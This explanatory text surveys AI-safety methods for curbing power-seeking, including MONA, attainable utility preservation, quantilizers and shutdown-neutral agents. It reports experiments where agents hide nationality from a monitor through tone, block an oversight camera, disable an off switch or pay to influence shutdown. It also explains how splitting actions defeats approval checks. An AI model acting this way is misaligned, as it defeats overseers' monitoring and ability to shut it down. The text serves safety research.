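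Designers can make many actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a bin or holding payments for a day. A patient agent gains little POWER from actions it can reliably undo, so most of the power it could gain comes from irreversible ones. If those need a person's approval, the agent can't easily gain much power on its own. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and five are irreversible, the person has to check only those five.

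Finer actions can make those checks harder. An agent that permanently deletes an archive one file at a time might send 200 requests, each of which looks harmless. A single request for the whole deletion would be easier to judge.

An agent may also be able to undo an action that its operators cannot. If it moves the only copy of a password, it can put the password back, but the operators are locked out until it does. Some actions are irreversible in ways that are easy to miss, such as showing a confidential document to an outsider. Requiring approval also slows the work down and gives an agent that wants more power a reason to mislead the person who approves its actions.

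### Training with a short horizon

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely if it leads to high reward later, even if nobody understands why it works. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this connection. The agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action actually leads to. Ordinary training reinforces fetching a second arm whenever the episode is long enough for the arm to pay off. Under MONA, training reinforces it only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

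Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

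In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality didn't affect its decisions, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

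The third environment is the closest to power-seeking, because the agent can disable its own oversight. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent with a long optimisation horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

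The approval must not depend on real outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and the result served as the approval. The trained model then learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned.

How much MONA reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval were perfect, MONA would find an optimal policy, but an agent can't learn a strategy, however good, that its overseer thinks is a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and patching are probably enough. MONA also doesn't remove goals that an agent acquired elsewhere, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

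MONA is unusual in that finer actions can make it safer. It only discourages plans that take several steps, so each step has to be too small for the agent to do serious harm. If an agent can run a script of twenty commands as one action, a dangerous plan may fit into a single step. Splitting the script into twenty actions lets the overseer judge each one, though the overseer then has to make twenty judgements. Splitting it into tokens would go too far, since nobody can say how useful a single token is.

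### Penalties for gaining or losing power

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Turner and colleagues define the agent's reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The auxiliary goals can be random. Equivalent actions have the same penalty, so adding copies of an action doesn't change the penalty. Turner and colleagues reject a penalty on empowerment because it depends too much on how designers encode the actions.

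The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, avoiding shutdown increases its ability to achieve nearly all of these goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds with random auxiliary goals. The table shows which agents achieved the best available result. One AUP agent learned by trial and error, and the other planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

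| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | AUP, trial and error | AUP, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling the off switch | No | No | Yes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The learning agent disabled the off switch because its AUP penalty compared doing so with doing nothing for only one step, before the shutdown would happen. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch makes this goal worth 250. Doing nothing for one step leaves it worth 249, since the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, even though the action will prevent a shutdown. The planning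 agent compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for several steps, after which the agent would be off, so the penalty was large enough to stop it from disabling the switch.

Even with this kind of planning ahead, the penalty can be small when an agent gains power gradually. Suppose a robot is ten steps from a master key, and the only auxiliary goal rewards time spent in a room that the key opens. The robot could fetch the key later, so the value of this goal already includes the reward from the room. Each step towards the key brings that reward forward by one step, which raises the goal's value by 0.4%. The ten steps together incur a relative penalty of about 4%, however valuable the room is. At λ = 0.67, as in the experiments, this takes less than 0.03 off the robot's reward.

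A more powerful action can make the penalty even smaller. If a new tool lets the robot get the key in one action, doing nothing delays the robot by only one step, and the total penalty drops to 0.4%. In this case, AUP penalizes the robot almost entirely for the time it saves rather than the power it gains.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in larger simulated worlds. It used four tasks in SafeLife, which randomly generates worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules determine which cells live or die. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. This is evidence that AUP can limit damage in complicated worlds, though these were still far simpler than a computer network.

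*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar penalty to language models, but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseer models. Each overseer scores every available action, and the penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The penalty grows stronger after a violation and weaker after safe steps, so that the violation rate approaches a target the designer sets.

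The experiments used games from the MACHIAVELLI collection. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of about five available actions, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same actions on criteria such as harm and honesty. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps. Violations count only if a less harmful action was available.

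| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target removed about two fifths of the violations with no apparent loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. The overseers rated ethical problems, not the agent's ability to achieve other goals, so this is more a test of the form of AUP's penalty than of a penalty on power.

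The number of violations the target allows also depends on how finely the designer divides a task, because the target applies per step. A 5% target allows about five violations in a task of 100 steps, but about 50 if the same task is divided into 1,000. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. For example, an agent could make one irreversible grab for power and still easily meet a 5% target.

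### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with maximising using the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market, even if doing so causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans that human traders would make. It ranks the plans by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction q.

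Let p(x) be the probability of plan x in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer samples only from the top fraction q of that distribution, so it picks x with probability at most p(x)/q. If harm is never negative, its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. For example, if people would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most once in 100,000 times.

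This bound holds if the agent quantilizes once, over whole plans. If it quantilizes separately at each of T steps, each choice can become 1/q times as likely, and the bound grows to (1/q)ᵀ. For q = 0.1 and ten steps, the factor is 10¹⁰ instead of 10. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions, each of which people take 1% of the time. People would cause it with probability 10⁻²⁰, but an agent that quantilizes at every step could cause it with probability 10⁻¹⁰.

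Finer steps make this worse. To keep the total factor at 10 over ten steps, q must be about 0.79 per step, so the agent can discard only the worst 21% of actions. Over 100 steps, it can discard only the worst 2.3%, which leaves little room to improve on the people it imitates. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but the agent must then commit to a plan in advance, including how it will respond to surprises.

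Extra copies of an action make no difference if they split the original action's probability. New actions are harder to handle because the trusted distribution has to cover them. If nobody has used a new tool, there is no record of safe use to imitate. Farquhar and colleagues similarly object that it is difficult to choose both the right distribution and the right fraction.

A comment on the online post *Explained simply* gives the main theoretical argument for quantilizers. If designers know only that the trusted distribution has limited expected harm, no other method can guarantee a better result. The comment also suggests best-of-N sampling as a simple approximation. A plan can be chosen only if it appears in the sample, so any plan is at most N times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

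The KL penalty used in training language models also keeps a policy near a reference, but it protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most ln 10, or about 2.3, from the trusted distribution. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million plan to about 20%, because KL divergence limits the average change, not the change for each plan.

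### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Elliott Thornley's approach is to change the agent's preferences and keep its available actions the same. In 2024, he studied an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* shows that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

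In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) want to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which they call POST-agents. A POST-agent would rather sort 20 letters than 10 in an hour, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. If trying to delay its shutdown meant sorting one fewer letter, whether it ended up running for one hour or two, it would have a reason not to try.

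The training groups several short episodes into a series and reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a length within that series. In a simplified version, the agent earns 1 for doing as well as possible at either length, and each repetition multiplies the reward for that length by 0.9. An agent that always runs for two hours earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 over four episodes, while an agent that tosses a coin earns about 3.71 on average. Choosing randomly is the best the agent can do, because the episodes look the same to it and so it can't deliberately alternate. In gridworld experiments, agents trained this way learned to pursue their goals effectively and to choose randomly between lengths.

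*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) later extended the method to language models. The paper's gridworld agents were 11% or 18% more useful in test environments than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. Its language model scored the maximum for usefulness and nearly the maximum for neutrality.

An accompanying post, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a test in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened, an option they had not encountered in training. Training lowered the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. After training, it was the most likely choice on 1% or less.

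This is encouraging, but the remaining probabilities are high for an agent that gets many chances. If an agent has a 30% chance of influencing its shutdown at each opportunity, and its choices are independent, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten opportunities. Having the agent always take its most likely option would almost eliminate the problem in this test, but it would also remove the random choice between lengths that the training is meant to produce.

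Language models may also be bad at choosing randomly. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models fail to sample from fairly simple distributions. For example, they strongly favour "C" as the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. But frontier models can convert random numbers from one standard distribution to another, so giving an agent a tool that supplies random numbers might help.

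Neutrality about trajectory length doesn't prevent other kinds of power-seeking. If a master key lets a robot sort more letters in the same hour, a POST-agent still has a reason to take it. How designers measure length also matters. If they count actions, a robot could start a program that runs for a week without making its trajectory longer. Measuring length by the clock would avoid this, but designers would still have to decide whether the trajectory ends when the robot stops or when the program does.

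In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad questions whether the problem justifies such a solution, arguing that technical proposals for shutdown greatly reduce performance. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness scores are some evidence against this, but they come from simple tasks. Thorstad also points out that one of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent that objects to tampering could want to keep working and still leave the button alone. He compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when asked.

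A harder test would put POST-trained models into realistic tasks with tools. *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides a way to do this: it takes recordings of agents at work and inserts a shutdown request. Unlike the agents on the Linux machine, these agents can check whether the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop.
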